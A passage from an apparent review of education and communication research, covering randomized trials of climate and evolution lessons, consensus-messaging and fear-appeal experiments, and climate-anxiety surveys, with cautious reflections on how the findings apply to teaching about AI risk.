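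The Next Generation Science Standards, which cover both climate change and evolution, might eventually provide better evidence. States began adopting them in 2013, and someone who started high school that year is about 27 now, old enough to have begun a career. But the standards changed the teaching of many topics at once, so comparing year groups could show their overall effect without isolating that of the climate lessons.

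## Classroom trials: what lessons on climate change and evolution change in students

Curriculum reforms change many things at once, but a randomized trial can test a particular lesson. Researchers in France, Italy and the United States have run such trials on climate change, although they followed people for only hours or months, whereas Arold followed them into adulthood.

### Three hours on carbon in French universities

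In 2024 more than 38,000 students at 500 French universities took a workshop called 2tonnes, named after the two tonnes of carbon dioxide each person could emit a year if the world is to meet the goals of the Paris Agreement. Before the workshop, students calculate their carbon footprint online. The three-hour session begins with a talk and a quiz about which activities emit most. Students then play eight rounds of a game that takes them towards 2050. In some rounds each student chooses changes to their own diet or travel, and in others the group debates and chooses policies, as a government would. Every choice has a cost, and after each round a computer model shows how far emissions have fallen.

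Bradley, Chazottes and colleagues (2026), in *Educational policies can strengthen climate coalitions*, tested the workshop at ten universities where it was compulsory. They couldn't withhold it from anyone, so they randomized the timing of a questionnaire. 943 students in 82 workshops answered just before the workshop began, and 902 students in another 85 workshops answered just after it ended.

Support for climate policies that require personal sacrifice was about 7 percentage points higher among students who answered after the workshop than among those who answered before it. It was about 41% rather than 34% for a tax that would double the price of beef, 62% rather than 55% for a ban on flights to places within six hours by train or bus, and 43% rather than 36% for a meat-free university canteen. The effect was small, at 0.16 standard deviations, the usual unit for comparing trials. The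 average student after the workshop was more supportive than about 56% of students before it, compared with 50% if the workshop had no effect. But Bradley and colleagues calculate that most attempts to change such views with information have effects of only 0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations.

The workshop seems to have worked by persuading students that the policies would reduce emissions. It did little to make climate change feel closer to them. It also improved their mood somewhat. Students could pick up to two emotions they felt about climate change, and the share who picked hope, calm, optimism or motivation rose by 8 percentage points. This doesn't show that fear fell, because a student could pick hope and still be frightened.

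Students who had taken the workshop did not pledge more to a climate charity. They could promise part of a possible €100 lottery prize, and on average they pledged €2.55 less than the other students, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The 7 points may be a little too high, for two reasons. First, students answered at the end of three hours on the subject, when they could guess which answers the organisers would like. Second, 22% of the students due to answer afterwards were absent or didn't finish the survey, compared with 16% of those due to answer before, and the students missing afterwards may have been the least impressed. Bradley and colleagues checked how much this could matter and found that their main conclusions held.

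The evidence on how long the effect lasted is weaker. Only 330 students, or 18%, answered a second survey six weeks later, and they were more left-wing and ate less meat than the rest. Among those who had first answered before the workshop, support for the beef tax had risen by 22 points and support for the meat-free canteen by 13, while support for the flight ban had not changed significantly. By then everyone had taken the workshop, so there was no comparison group. The effect on support for the beef tax is also unlikely to have tripled in six weeks, as the 22-point rise would imply. The follow-up suggests that some of the effect lasted, but it doesn't reliably show how much.

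Students who felt closest to a centre-right or right-wing party seemed to respond less. The difference was significant only for the canteen, where it was 11 points, larger than the average effect. The trial could reliably detect only differences of at least 9 or 10 points, so it could easily have missed smaller ones on beef and flights. Students who ate more meat or flew more, and so had more to lose, responded about as much as the others.

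The 22-point rise in scores on two factual questions about the average French carbon footprint is better evidence that the workshop taught something than the rise in support for a beef tax. Whether to tax beef is an open policy question, so greater support for a tax is not in itself a sign of good teaching.

### From teacher to student in Italy

The French workshop had its own trained facilitators. School systems have to rely on their existing teachers, and in the American surveys many teachers knew little about the climate. In autumn 2020, Italy made climate change part of compulsory civic education in every grade. In *Climate Change in the Classroom*, Carattini, Giustinelli and Veronesi (2026) used the reform to test whether training teachers would change what students know and think.

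The researchers built a free online course on the physical science of climate change, the effects of warming and the possible responses, including carbon taxes. It included slides, videos and quizzes that teachers could use in class. They invited every secondary school in the country and randomized access by province, because teachers in the same town might share the materials. Teachers in some provinces could start in September 2020, while the rest waited until the end of the school year and served as the comparison group.

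In all, the course trained 9,363 teachers in 2,848 schools, but the trial evaluates only the first edition, in which 3,337 of them enrolled. The researchers surveyed 2,906 teachers before and after that edition. Teachers who took the course answered the second survey about four months after finishing, on average. The table shows the effect of offering the course. The figures for teachers are calculated from percentage changes in the paper.

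| Outcome | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on climate questions | +2.7 points | almost +6 points |
| Answers of "I do not know" | −2.6 points | about −4 points |
| Stated probability that climate change is happening | No significant change | about +5 points |
| Stated probability that humans are causing it | +1.8 points | about +5 points |

These figures compare all teachers in one set of provinces with all teachers in the other, whether or not they took the course. About 60% of eligible teachers finished it, and their own scores rose by nearly 5 points.

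Students gained more than their teachers, which is surprising because the course could reach them only through the teachers. The teachers may have had less left to learn, since they already answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, while students answered fewer than half. The students' larger gain may also reflect who answered the survey. Only 447 students answered both surveys, so the researchers relied on the 2,413 who answered the later one, many of them at a teacher's invitation. If teachers who had just taken the course were more likely to invite keen classes, students in those provinces would look better informed without having learned more. The two groups of students had similar backgrounds, but they may still have differed in how much the subject interested them.

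After the course, teachers also reported feeling less defenceless and slightly more hopeful. Students' ratings of depression and powerlessness fell by about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers don't report a significant change in fear or worry, which had been among the students' strongest feelings at the start.

Students' support for regulating emissions and for a treaty to cut Italy's emissions by 90% each rose by 4 to 5 points, but their support for a carbon tax did not rise significantly. Teachers reported driving less and planned to fly less, though plans to give up flying were easy to make in April 2021, during the pandemic. Teachers' eating habits did not change, although they came to think avoiding meat was more effective.

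The three researchers wrote in IZA World of Labor's *Climate education works and can be scaled* that schools can deliver climate education on a large scale and that it could be among the best policies in the long run. The trial supports their claim about scale much better than their claim about the long run. The trial is also better evidence for training teachers than the American surveys, which couldn't separate the effect of taking a course from differences in the kind of teacher who chooses to take one.

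### From child to parent in North Carolina

Carattini and colleagues had hoped to measure the effect on parents too, but too few parents took part. Lawson (2019) and a team at North Carolina State University had already tried this on a much smaller scale, with pupils aged 10 to 14 in the state's coastal counties. The team included Stevenson and Peterson, whose earlier survey of pupils found that the gap between individualists and communitarians was narrower among those who knew more about the climate.

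In the new lessons, pupils did four classroom activities on weather, climate and local wildlife, worked on a practical project with a local organisation, and interviewed their parents about how the weather had changed. Lawson's team measured concern about climate change at the start and end of the school year on a scale from −8 to +8, using data from 238 families. Concern rose by 2.05 points more among children who had the new lessons than among those who didn't. Among parents, the difference was 4.29 points.

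Oddly, the parents changed twice as much as the children who had the lessons. The parents' difference falls to 1.57 points after adjusting for several factors, including starting scores and the rise in each child's own concern. Lawson's team concluded that the lessons affected parents entirely by raising the children's concern, but in that case adjusting for the children's concern should have left no difference. The interview is an obvious alternative explanation, since it made parents talk about the subject however worried their child was.

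The most surprising result is weaker than it first appears. Concern rose most among conservative parents (about 92 of the 292), who were the least concerned to begin with. The published estimate of how much more strongly their concern rose with their child's is 0.122, with a standard error of 0.069. The estimate is about 1.8 times its standard error, and researchers normally look for a ratio of about 2 before they call a result significant. Lawson's team called it significant anyway, along with findings that fathers changed more than mothers and that daughters persuaded their parents better than sons did. Those ratios are only 1.1 for fathers and 1.4 for daughters.

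The groups also became less comparable as the study went on. The team invited 100 randomly chosen teachers, and the 26 who agreed to take part were randomly split into two groups of 13. Five withdrew after losing teaching time to Hurricane Matthew, four of them from the group with the new lessons. Only 15 stayed for both years. In the second year every teacher taught the new lessons, so families who joined then had no comparison group from the same year. Fewer than half of the households answered the surveys. The study is reasonable evidence that lessons can influence parents, but it can't establish that conservatives changed their views the most.

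### The average of 33 studies

*The effect of school science education on students' climate literacy* (Chen et al., 2026) is a meta-analysis that estimates the average effect of climate lessons in science courses. It combines 60 results from 33 studies, most of them in secondary schools. Many of the studies supplied several results, and results from the same classroom tend to be similar, so treating them as independent would make the average look more certain than it is. Chen's team therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance error from differences within a study and differences between studies.

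| Outcome | Results | Average effect (standard deviations) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 46 | 1.08 | 0.71 to 1.45 |
| Attitudes | 11 | 0.88 | 0.17 to 1.60 |
| Action | 3 | 0.34 | −0.63 to 1.32 |

An effect of 1.08 would mean that the average pupil who took the lessons did better than about 86% of pupils who did not. That is a very large effect for teaching that lasted less than a month in half of the results. A broader 2025 meta-analysis, cited by Chen's team, found an effect of 0.77 on climate knowledge.

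The main reason to doubt the 0.88 figure is that studies could qualify without a comparison group, as long as they tested pupils before and after the lessons. Pupils often do better on a test the second time, and some would have learned about the climate elsewhere between the tests. The French randomized trial's effect of 0.16 was on support for policies, so it isn't directly comparable with 0.88, but it is a better guide to how much a short lesson is likely to change opinions.

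The results behind the average also vary enormously, and chance error accounts for only 1.7% of the differences between them. Chen's team dropped one result from a Nigerian chemistry study because its effect, more than 16 standard deviations, was too large to believe, but they kept three others from the same study. Those three are among the five results behind the finding that climate lessons work best in chemistry, and two of them are among the eleven behind the average for attitudes.

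Publication bias could inflate the figures further. It arises when studies that find no effect go unpublished, and it affects small studies most, because journals may publish a large study whatever its result. Chen's team found that smaller studies tended to report larger effects. They then estimated how many studies were missing and got zero, so they attributed the pattern to real differences between the studies. Their estimation method is unreliable when results vary this much, so bias remains possible.

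The result for action rests on two studies with fewer than 140 pupils in total, and is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. Bradley and colleagues cite other meta-analyses in which education was among the least effective ways to change environmental behaviour, and their own result on donations supports this. A climate lesson will probably improve pupils' knowledge, but there is little reason yet to expect it to change what they do.

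### Teaching evolution to religious students

More facts may not persuade religious students who reject evolution, because many believe that accepting it would mean giving up their faith. Most American biology students are religious, but only about a quarter of biologists are, so lecturers may not notice this problem or know how to talk about it. In *A Call to Use Cultural Competence When Teaching Evolution*, Elizabeth Barnes and Sara Brownell, who study how universities teach biology, proposed a way to address it.

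The approach is now called conflict-reducing teaching, and it has two main parts. Lecturers give examples of religious scientists and religious leaders who accept evolution. They also make clear that students are free to decide for themselves whether to accept it.

The first tests measured whether students still saw a conflict between religion and evolution. *Impact of a Short Evolution Module on Students' Perceived Conflict* describes a two-week module. Scientific American (2017) reported that among 60 students surveyed before and after it, the number who saw a conflict fell by half. The team later cut the module to six minutes. *Reconciling evolution* reports that six minutes of such teaching reduced perceived conflict in 80% of the students sampled. Some of these students may just have been repeating what they had heard minutes earlier. Students can also stop seeing a conflict without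 accepting evolution.

*Role models, compatibility, and knowledge lead to increased evolution acceptance* measured acceptance itself, at several colleges and universities that used a similar module. It used three scales, which covered small changes within species, the origin of new species and human evolution. Religious students became more accepting on two of the three scales at four of the institutions, but did not change significantly at two others. The students did not become less religious, and Arold likewise did not find a loss of faith after the curriculum reforms.

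The largest study, *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education* (Aini, Supriya and colleagues, including Barnes and Brownell, 2024), surveyed 6,719 students in 55 biology courses across 14 American states before and after they learned about evolution. Highly religious Christians accepted human evolution more after the course if they said their lecturer had given examples of religious people who accept it. Students of every religion and none accepted it more if they felt free to make up their own minds.

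Aini and colleagues wrote that using these practices "will positively impact Christian students' views". Their study can't show that because it didn't randomly assign the practices. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a Christian who is coming to accept evolution may be more likely to notice and remember a religious scientist, and a student who agrees with the lecturer is unlikely to feel pushed. Students' answers usually matched recordings and materials from six courses, which makes it less likely that they imagined the practices. However, lecturers who use the practices may also be better teachers in other ways.

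Professors at secular universities have often told researchers that they are unwilling to teach this way. The RISE Center at Arizona State University has announced a review in which Barnes and Brownell discuss this resistance alongside ten years of research. The resistance has respectable grounds, since a bishop's acceptance of evolution is not evidence that evolution happened, and Hand objected to persuading pupils by anything other than evidence. But the example is meant to correct the belief that no religious person can accept evolution, and it is excellent evidence against that belief.

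The second part of the approach, telling students the choice is theirs, resembles the New York teacher's remark about not caring whether pupils believed in evolution. Berkman and Plutzer thought that remark made evolution look like a matter of taste. Aini's results suggest that leaving the choice to students may do the opposite, at least at college. The effect may depend on whether the teacher is equally clear that the evidence is overwhelming, but no study here tests that.

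### Whether the lessons pushed groups apart

None of these studies found that a political or religious group moved away from the scientific evidence after a lesson. This is reassuring because, in the surveys of adults, better-informed conservatives were sometimes less accepting of climate science. The gap between groups may still have widened, though, if one group learned more than the other.

Few trials are large enough to detect whether people on the left and right respond differently to a lesson. Detecting a difference in response between two groups of equal size takes about four times as many students as detecting an average effect of the same size. The French trial had just enough students to detect its 7-point effect, so it would have needed more than 7,000 to detect a left-right difference of that size. Lawson's team had 292 parents. The Italian trial had more people, but its main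 results don't compare them by politics.

In the French trial, the clearest sign of a political difference concerned meat in the canteen, a policy question. Trials should measure students' beliefs about facts separately from their views on policy, because only a widening political gap on the facts would suggest that a lesson had made some students reject evidence.

### What the better lessons have in common

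The trials tested whole packages, so we can't tell which features made the lessons work. Bradley and colleagues admit that they can't separate the effect of the game from that of the talk, the discussion or the personal carbon footprint. They credit active learning and may be right, but they didn't compare the workshop with a lecture on the same material. Chen's team found the same average effect with and without digital technology, which is one reason not to buy software for this purpose.

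The feature of these lessons most likely to matter is probably teaching about responses as well as dangers. The French and Italian lessons both covered what governments and individuals could do and how much it would help. Both changed students' beliefs about which policies work and left them feeling somewhat better about a frightening subject. The evolution studies suggest that it may also matter to make clear that students can accept the evidence without leaving their community. None of the studies described here tested either idea by teaching the same lesson with and without that one feature.

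Teachers of AI risk could copy the French workshop's format more easily than its content. When a student gives up beef in the game, the model can use known emissions figures to calculate the reduction. Nobody has comparable figures for how much a licensing law or a pause would reduce the chance of losing control of AI, so a game that scored those choices would present its designer's guesses as measurements.

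## Short experiments on presenting two sides and warning of danger

Unlike the classroom trials, a short experiment can change one feature of a message and keep everything else the same. Researchers randomly assign adults to read different versions of a short text, usually online, and question them straight afterwards. This shows how a particular wording or format affects readers in the first few minutes, but not how a term of lessons affects pupils.

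### One expert per side

A teacher who presents both sides could try to correct false balance by also saying how many experts take each side. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether giving these numbers is enough.

In the main experiment, 393 American adults saw how a panel of leading economists had voted on one of four statements. The economists largely agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93% thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. They were split on the other two. One was that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled people to find work, which 38% agreed with and 36% disagreed with. Everyone saw the percentages, and about half also read a short comment from one economist on each side.

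On the two statements with broad agreement, people who read the comments perceived less agreement among the economists than did people who saw only the percentages. They were also less likely to think the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. On the split statements, the comments made little difference. Showing the percentages before or after the comments did not change how much agreement people perceived.

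Koehler had already found a similar pattern with film reviews. People estimated a film's overall score from a count of its good, mixed and bad reviews, and some also read extracts from the best and worst review. When they had to rate each extract first, the extracts lowered the average estimate for well-reviewed films from 89 to 84 out of 100 and hardly changed the estimate for mediocre ones. The effect was largest in this version, at 0.59 standard deviations, and about half as large when people could skim the extracts. Students who spend a whole lesson on two opposing articles give them far more attention, so the distortion could be larger still.

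Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes experiments in which people gave less weight to climate change deniers after reading a clear statement of where most experts stand. Koehler's results suggest that such a statement reduces the distortion without removing it.

### Two speakers or a spread of estimates

There is no consensus on the chance of an AI takeover for a debate between two speakers to hide, but the debate can still misrepresent the disagreement. The panel of economists in Koehler's experiments was almost evenly divided on the minimum wage, so one comment per side fairly represented those who had taken a side, but neither comment represented the 27% who were uncertain. Estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty, and a debate between the two extremes leaves out everyone in between. Koehler suggests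 that opposing comments may lead people to imagine two camps of equal size, though the experiments did not test that explanation.

The alternative is to show pupils a chart of many experts' estimates. Two studies offer some indirect support. Koehler's participants judged agreement best when they saw only the table of votes. *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) found that people gave higher estimates of agreement among climate scientists after reading a number than after reading a description in words. Both studies concerned the share of experts who accept a statement, which is simpler than a spread of probabilities. No published experiment appears to have compared a chart of AI forecasts with two speakers.

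A chart could use researchers' estimates of risk from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used as a benchmark. That survey is already three years old, and a chart of AI researchers alone would be open to Philip Ball's objection that building AI does not make someone an authority on humanity's future. Because a chart does not include arguments, a sensible lesson would probably show the chart first and then give pupils the reasoning of people at several points along it, including the middle.

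### Consensus statements and advance warnings

In most experiments on telling people what experts think, the message is that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. In some, researchers also warn people about a misleading argument, and explain what is wrong with it, before they see it. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine.

Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, tested the effects of presenting two sides and of warning people about misinformation on 2,167 Americans. The misinformation came from a real petition, which claimed that 31,000 American scientists rejected the case for dangerous warming. Some participants read a short warning that politically motivated groups try to make scientists look divided. Others read a longer warning, which added that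 fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that the names included Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls.

*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) reports an experiment with 714 Americans that used a subtler text, a news article presenting mainstream climate scientists and contrarians as equals. Everyone read the article except a control group of 142. The warning in this experiment explained how the tobacco industry had once staged a fake debate in the same way. The table shows people's average estimate, after reading, of how many climate scientists agree.

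| What people read | Petition experiment | Two-sided article experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No message about the consensus | 73% | 69% |
| Misleading text only | 63% | 64% |
| Consensus statement, then misleading text | 73% | 86% |
| Warning, then misleading text | Not tested | 70% |
| Consensus statement and warning, then misleading text | 80% (short) or 84% (long) | 84% |

The petition cancelled the benefit of the consensus statement, but the two-sided article did not. Cook and colleagues suggest that the petition did so because it openly denied the consensus, while the article only implied there was none. Warnings helped against the petition, but they also repeated that scientists agree, so some of their benefit may have come from the repetition. In the other experiment, adding a warning to the consensus statement did not help.

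These tests are also lenient, because a person who reads "97%" and then estimates the percentage can score well by remembering the number. Van der Linden and colleagues found that the consensus statement raised estimates by 1.23 standard deviations compared with the control group, but their messages had no notable effect on whether people believed in climate change or worried about it.

The largest later test found a much smaller effect, even on estimates of scientific agreement. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,527 people. The 97% message raised their estimates by 0.47 standard deviations, belief that humans are causing warming by 0.10, and worry by 0.05. There was weak evidence against any direct effect on support for public action. The effect on estimates may have been smaller than the earlier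 1.23 partly because the international participants' initial estimates were only 12 points below the true figure, while the Americans' were about 26 points below it. The samples were not representative, as about two-thirds of the participants had a degree.

Researchers also disagree about whether the message polarizes people. An earlier study by Cook and Lewandowsky found that strong supporters of free markets became less accepting of climate change after reading it. Većkalov and colleagues found weak evidence of the reverse, with people on the right correcting their estimates slightly more because they started further from the correct figure. In the petition experiment, Republicans lowered their estimates by 8 points after reading the consensus statement and then the petition. But Republicans who read only the petition lowered theirs by 9, so the petition probably caused the drop, not the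 statement.

People learn what experts think but barely change their own minds, which is disappointing for climate teachers. A teacher covering the chance of an AI takeover should be content with that result, because the question is open by the epistemic criterion.

Advance warnings are riskier when the question is still open. The warning about staged debates lowered trust in contrarian climate scientists, which was reasonable given the evidence against them. A teacher who warned a class only about the tricks of AI companies, or only about those of doomsayers, would be telling pupils whom to distrust. A second experiment by Cook and colleagues, with 392 people, offers a better model. About half of them read a warning about fake experts, illustrated by an old cigarette advertisement that cited the approval of 20,679 physicians. The warning didn't mention the petition that some of them read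 next, but it stopped the petition from dividing supporters and opponents of free markets. Pupils could learn to spot fake experts this way, then look for them on every side of the AI debate.

### Fear and the need for something to do

A fear appeal describes a danger and recommends a way to avoid it. Psychologists disagree about whether fear motivates people or makes them stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results, mostly on health, from 248 samples with 27,372 people. Frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations on average. In the 17 samples of high school students, the figure was 0.35, with a range from 0.09 to 0.60. The researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

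The effect was 0.43 when the message said that people were able to take the recommended action or that it would work, and 0.21 when it said neither. Messages also worked better when they recommended a one-time action, such as getting vaccinated, than when they recommended a lasting habit. Very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, although this comparison is based on only 21 samples.

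*Threatening communication*, a stricter re-analysis, found that a greater threat changed behaviour only when people had good reason to think they could do something about it. The effect was then 0.31. The re-analysis included only studies that measured what people did and that varied the threat separately from people's sense of being able to respond. Only six studies qualified, which is very few, but they isolate the role of a feasible action better than Tannenbaum and colleagues could by comparing messages that differed in many other ways.

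Fear appeals also raise fear much more than they persuade. In the 71 samples where researchers measured fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation but moved people towards the recommendation by only 0.30 standard deviations. Separate studies of distress address whether such fear lasts.

A leaflet about tetanus can recommend an injection, but a fifteen-year-old has no equivalent protection against humans losing control of a superintelligence. A teacher who promised that writing to a politician would keep the class safe would be lying. Pupils could sign a petition for a pause, but a teacher who recommended it would be promoting one answer to an open policy question. Teachers can suggest more practical steps against present harms, such as checking a suspicious video or no longer confiding in a chatbot. For loss of control, they can describe what researchers and governments are trying,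 though the fear-appeal studies do not show that hearing about other people's efforts has the same effect as having something to do.

### Messages about AI

Some critics say that talk of AI catastrophe distracts from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in the journal Nature that called such talk fearmongering and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. They were much more concerned about present harms than about existential risk, and the catastrophe headlines did not distract them from those harms. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich announcement that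 public debate about the two kinds of risk need not be "either-or".

This is good evidence about concern, but schools also have limited teaching time. Reading a headline takes seconds, while an hour on AI takeover would leave New York's high school students only half an hour of their compulsory AI teaching for deepfakes and biased answers, however concerned they remained about these problems.

Other experiments have tested which messages make people act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children mobilised people most, and messages about existential risk mobilised them least. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, found something similar in a randomized trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post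 *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100 for willingness to act, the lowest of the harms tested.

Campaigners could reasonably conclude from this that it is better to talk about jobs, but the finding doesn't support the same conclusion for teachers. Pupils' willingness to campaign doesn't show whether they understand the arguments, and a topic can be worth an hour of class time even if it leads nobody to protest.

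Evidence on policy support is harder to interpret because small changes in a question can change the answers a lot. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters in which support for government oversight of AI ranged from 59% to 78%, depending on how the question described it. The institute campaigns for such oversight, and some versions of the question described different policies, so wording alone may not explain the whole gap. Even so, the 19-point gap is far larger than the 7-point increase in support that the French climate workshop produced for its policies. If a trial's questions changed between the first and second survey, researchers could easily mistake the effect of the new wording for an effect of the lesson.

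Few studies have measured whether AI risk messages change people's estimates of the danger. In March 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* surveyed perceived risk, confidence and priorities among the audience at a Harvard book talk, before and after the talk. A talk is more like a lesson than a headline is, but these people had chosen to attend. With only one audience, the survey also cannot separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering the same questions twice in one evening.

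### From five minutes to a term

Multiplying the effect of five minutes' reading by the number of lessons in a term would not reliably predict the effect of a term's teaching. Repetition might make a small effect grow, or pupils might get used to a message that startled them the first time. In the consensus and warning experiments above, people answered questions in the same sitting as they saw the messages, and van der Linden and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell how quickly the benefit of a warning fades.

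The readers were also unusual. Koehler paid them 25 cents each. In the experiment with the two-sided article, the researchers excluded 341 of the original 1,092 participants for failing attention checks, but teachers also have to teach students who don't pay attention.

Participants in these experiments read alone, while pupils in a classroom can ask what a number means, argue with a friend or notice that the teacher looks worried. Discussion might correct the false impression pupils get from seeing two speakers, or it might spread that impression to pupils who had read the chart correctly. A five-minute experiment on adults reading alone cannot show which is more likely.

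## Studies of fear: climate change, nuclear war and AI

A frightening message can raise fear within minutes, but teachers need to know whether the fear lasts and whether it disrupts pupils' lives. Most research on this is about climate change, and the best-known survey shows how hard such fear is to measure.

### Ten thousand young people

*Climate anxiety in children and young people* (Hickman, Marks et al., 2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in May and June 2021, 1,000 in each of ten countries. It found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change. Climate change made them afraid, according to 67% of respondents, while 56% said it made them think humanity was doomed and 39% said it made them hesitant to have children. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change negatively affected their daily lives.

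These averages combine very different countries, six of which appear in the table.

| Country | Very or extremely worried | Daily life affected |
|---|---|---|
| Philippines | 84% | 74% |
| India | 68% | 74% |
| Portugal | 65% | 37% |
| Nigeria | 51% | 66% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| United States | 46% | 26% |

Each country counts equally whatever its population, so the averages don't describe the world's young people. They don't describe schoolchildren either, because the average participant was nearly 21.

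The participants came from online panels, whose members volunteer to answer surveys for points, so the sample left out young people without internet access. Hickman's team avoided one bias by not revealing the topic in advance. But more than 15,500 people started the survey and only 10,000 completed it, and those with little interest in the climate may have been more likely to drop out. The campaigning organisation Avaaz paid for the survey and arranged the data collection but had no role in the analysis.

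The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. Participants answered yes, no or "prefer not to say" to each of 14 feelings, 12 of them unpleasant. They also saw seven thoughts about climate change, all negative. Some people tend to say yes whatever the question. In the Philippines, 90% said climate change made them afraid and 48% said it made them indifferent, so more than a third must have said both. Hickman and colleagues point out that people agreed with negative statements more often than with positive or neutral ones. A habit of saying yes can't explain that difference, but it could still have inflated every percentage.

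The survey also can't show how many people were ill, because it did not measure mental health. Hickman and colleagues describe climate anxiety as a rational response that does not imply illness. Psychiatrists diagnose generalized anxiety disorder only when worry lasts for months, is hard to control and causes serious distress or interferes with ordinary life. Someone who said their daily life was affected could have meant one bad night or a term of missed school. In Nigeria, more people reported an effect on daily life than were very worried, perhaps because some were thinking of the floods and heat themselves rather than their feelings about them.

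The correlation between worry and reported effects on daily life was only 0.22, so differences in worry accounted for about 5% of the differences in those effects. The 59% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many young people were struggling.

Hickman's team argue that governments' failure to act contributes to the distress. Among equally worried people, those who felt betrayed by governments had more negative thoughts about climate change. But people who felt reassured by governments were slightly more likely to report an effect on daily life, the opposite of what the argument implies. Differences between countries could explain this, since young Indians reported both high reassurance and large effects. Either way, a single survey can't show that government inaction caused the distress.

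### Whether worry harms or helps

Other research has linked climate worry to poor mental health. *Hope and Fear*, a study of older adolescents in northern California, cites evidence that young Californians who felt nervous, depressed or stressed about the climate had higher rates of psychological distress and suicidal thoughts. It also cites a 2023 survey of young American adults in which 38% said their feelings about climate change affected their daily lives. But teenagers who are already depressed may be more likely to feel distressed about the climate. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years to see which came first, and even then something else, such as trouble at home, could have caused both.

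Studies are also hard to compare because they define climate anxiety differently. A scoping review, *climate change-related anxiety and worry in children, adolescents, and young adults*, found that some definitions emphasise emotions and others thoughts or the ability to function. A pupil who thinks about climate change every day but sleeps and studies normally could count as highly anxious in one study and not in another.

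Evidence from counselling is sparse. *'There's no helpline'* reports interviews about climate distress with young people, counsellors and staff at partner organisations. One of the partner staff, who also worked as a counsellor, said the issue was not coming up in sessions with young people. Others thought some worry about the climate was healthy. One counsellor's experience proves little, and young people may not see climate change as something to raise with a counsellor. Still, if climate worry were disabling a large share of young people, counsellors would probably hear about it often.

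A lesson that makes students more worried has not necessarily harmed them. *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents* reports that research increasingly finds that climate anxiety prompts people to act, although intense anxiety can sometimes paralyse them. *Eco-anxiety in children*, a review, found two studies in which the more worried participants were also more hopeful.

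### Ojala's three ways of coping

Maria Ojala, a Swedish psychologist, has studied what young people do with their worry about the climate. She distinguishes three ways of coping:

- **Problem-focused coping** means trying to do something about climate change, for example by looking for information, saving energy or joining a campaign.
- **Emotion-focused coping** means trying to get rid of the bad feeling. Some young people tell themselves the threat is exaggerated or distract themselves, while others turn to friends or dwell on their fear.
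- **Meaning-focused coping** means accepting that the problem is real while finding grounds for hope, such as earlier problems that society overcame or trust in scientists.

In one study, 348 Swedes answered a questionnaire about how they dealt with worry and what gave them hope. They were schoolchildren of about 12, high school students of about 16 and university students of about 23. *Positive Youth Development in the Context of Climate Change*, a review that summarises the study, reports that all three groups drew hope mainly from meaning-focused coping. To control worry, they most often distanced themselves from the subject or tried to do something about it. Distancing was more common among the children than in the older groups.

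Ojala then surveyed 321 adolescents with an average age of 17. Those who used more problem-focused or meaning-focused coping felt more able to help the environment and did more for it. But *Intergenerational concern relates to constructive coping and emotional reactions to climate change* reports Ojala's finding that young people who used more problem-focused coping also had more negative feelings. The link was weaker among those who also used meaning-focused coping.

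One explanation is that trying to solve a global problem alone is discouraging. *Meaning making and fostering radical hope* warns that problem-focused coping can make children feel too responsible, leading to guilt or burn-out. A study of coping in Poland, *A wise person plants a tree*, suggests that acting with other people may reduce distress. Another explanation is that the most worried young people may be the most likely to act, in which case acting did not make them feel worse. Ojala's questionnaires cannot distinguish between these explanations.

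Her evidence has other limits. *Understanding the Spectrum of Anxiety Responses to Climate Change*, a review of qualitative research, praised the response rate and age range of the 348-person study but criticised its poor description of how she chose the sample. According to *Meaning making and fostering radical hope*, nobody has yet validated her model across different populations of children.

Ojala has also asked Swedish high school students how their teachers respond to negative feelings about social problems. Students who thought their teachers took those feelings seriously and talked about solutions tended to have the kind of hope associated with taking action. Those who thought their teachers dismissed the feelings were more likely to base their hope on denying the problem. Hopeful students may see their teachers more kindly, so this does not prove that the teachers' responses caused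 the difference. In Hickman's survey, almost half of those who talked to others about climate change said that people had ignored or dismissed them.

Some of Ojala's work would help a teacher of AI risk, but the categories need changing. Ojala counts "the threat is exaggerated" as a way of avoiding a bad feeling, which is fair when the threat is well established. But a pupil who says it about an AI takeover may have weighed the arguments and reached a reasonable conclusion. Trust is also harder to recommend as a source of hope about AI. A climate teacher can point to emissions that have fallen, but an AI risk teacher should let the class discuss whether AI companies deserve trust.

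### The bomb in the classroom

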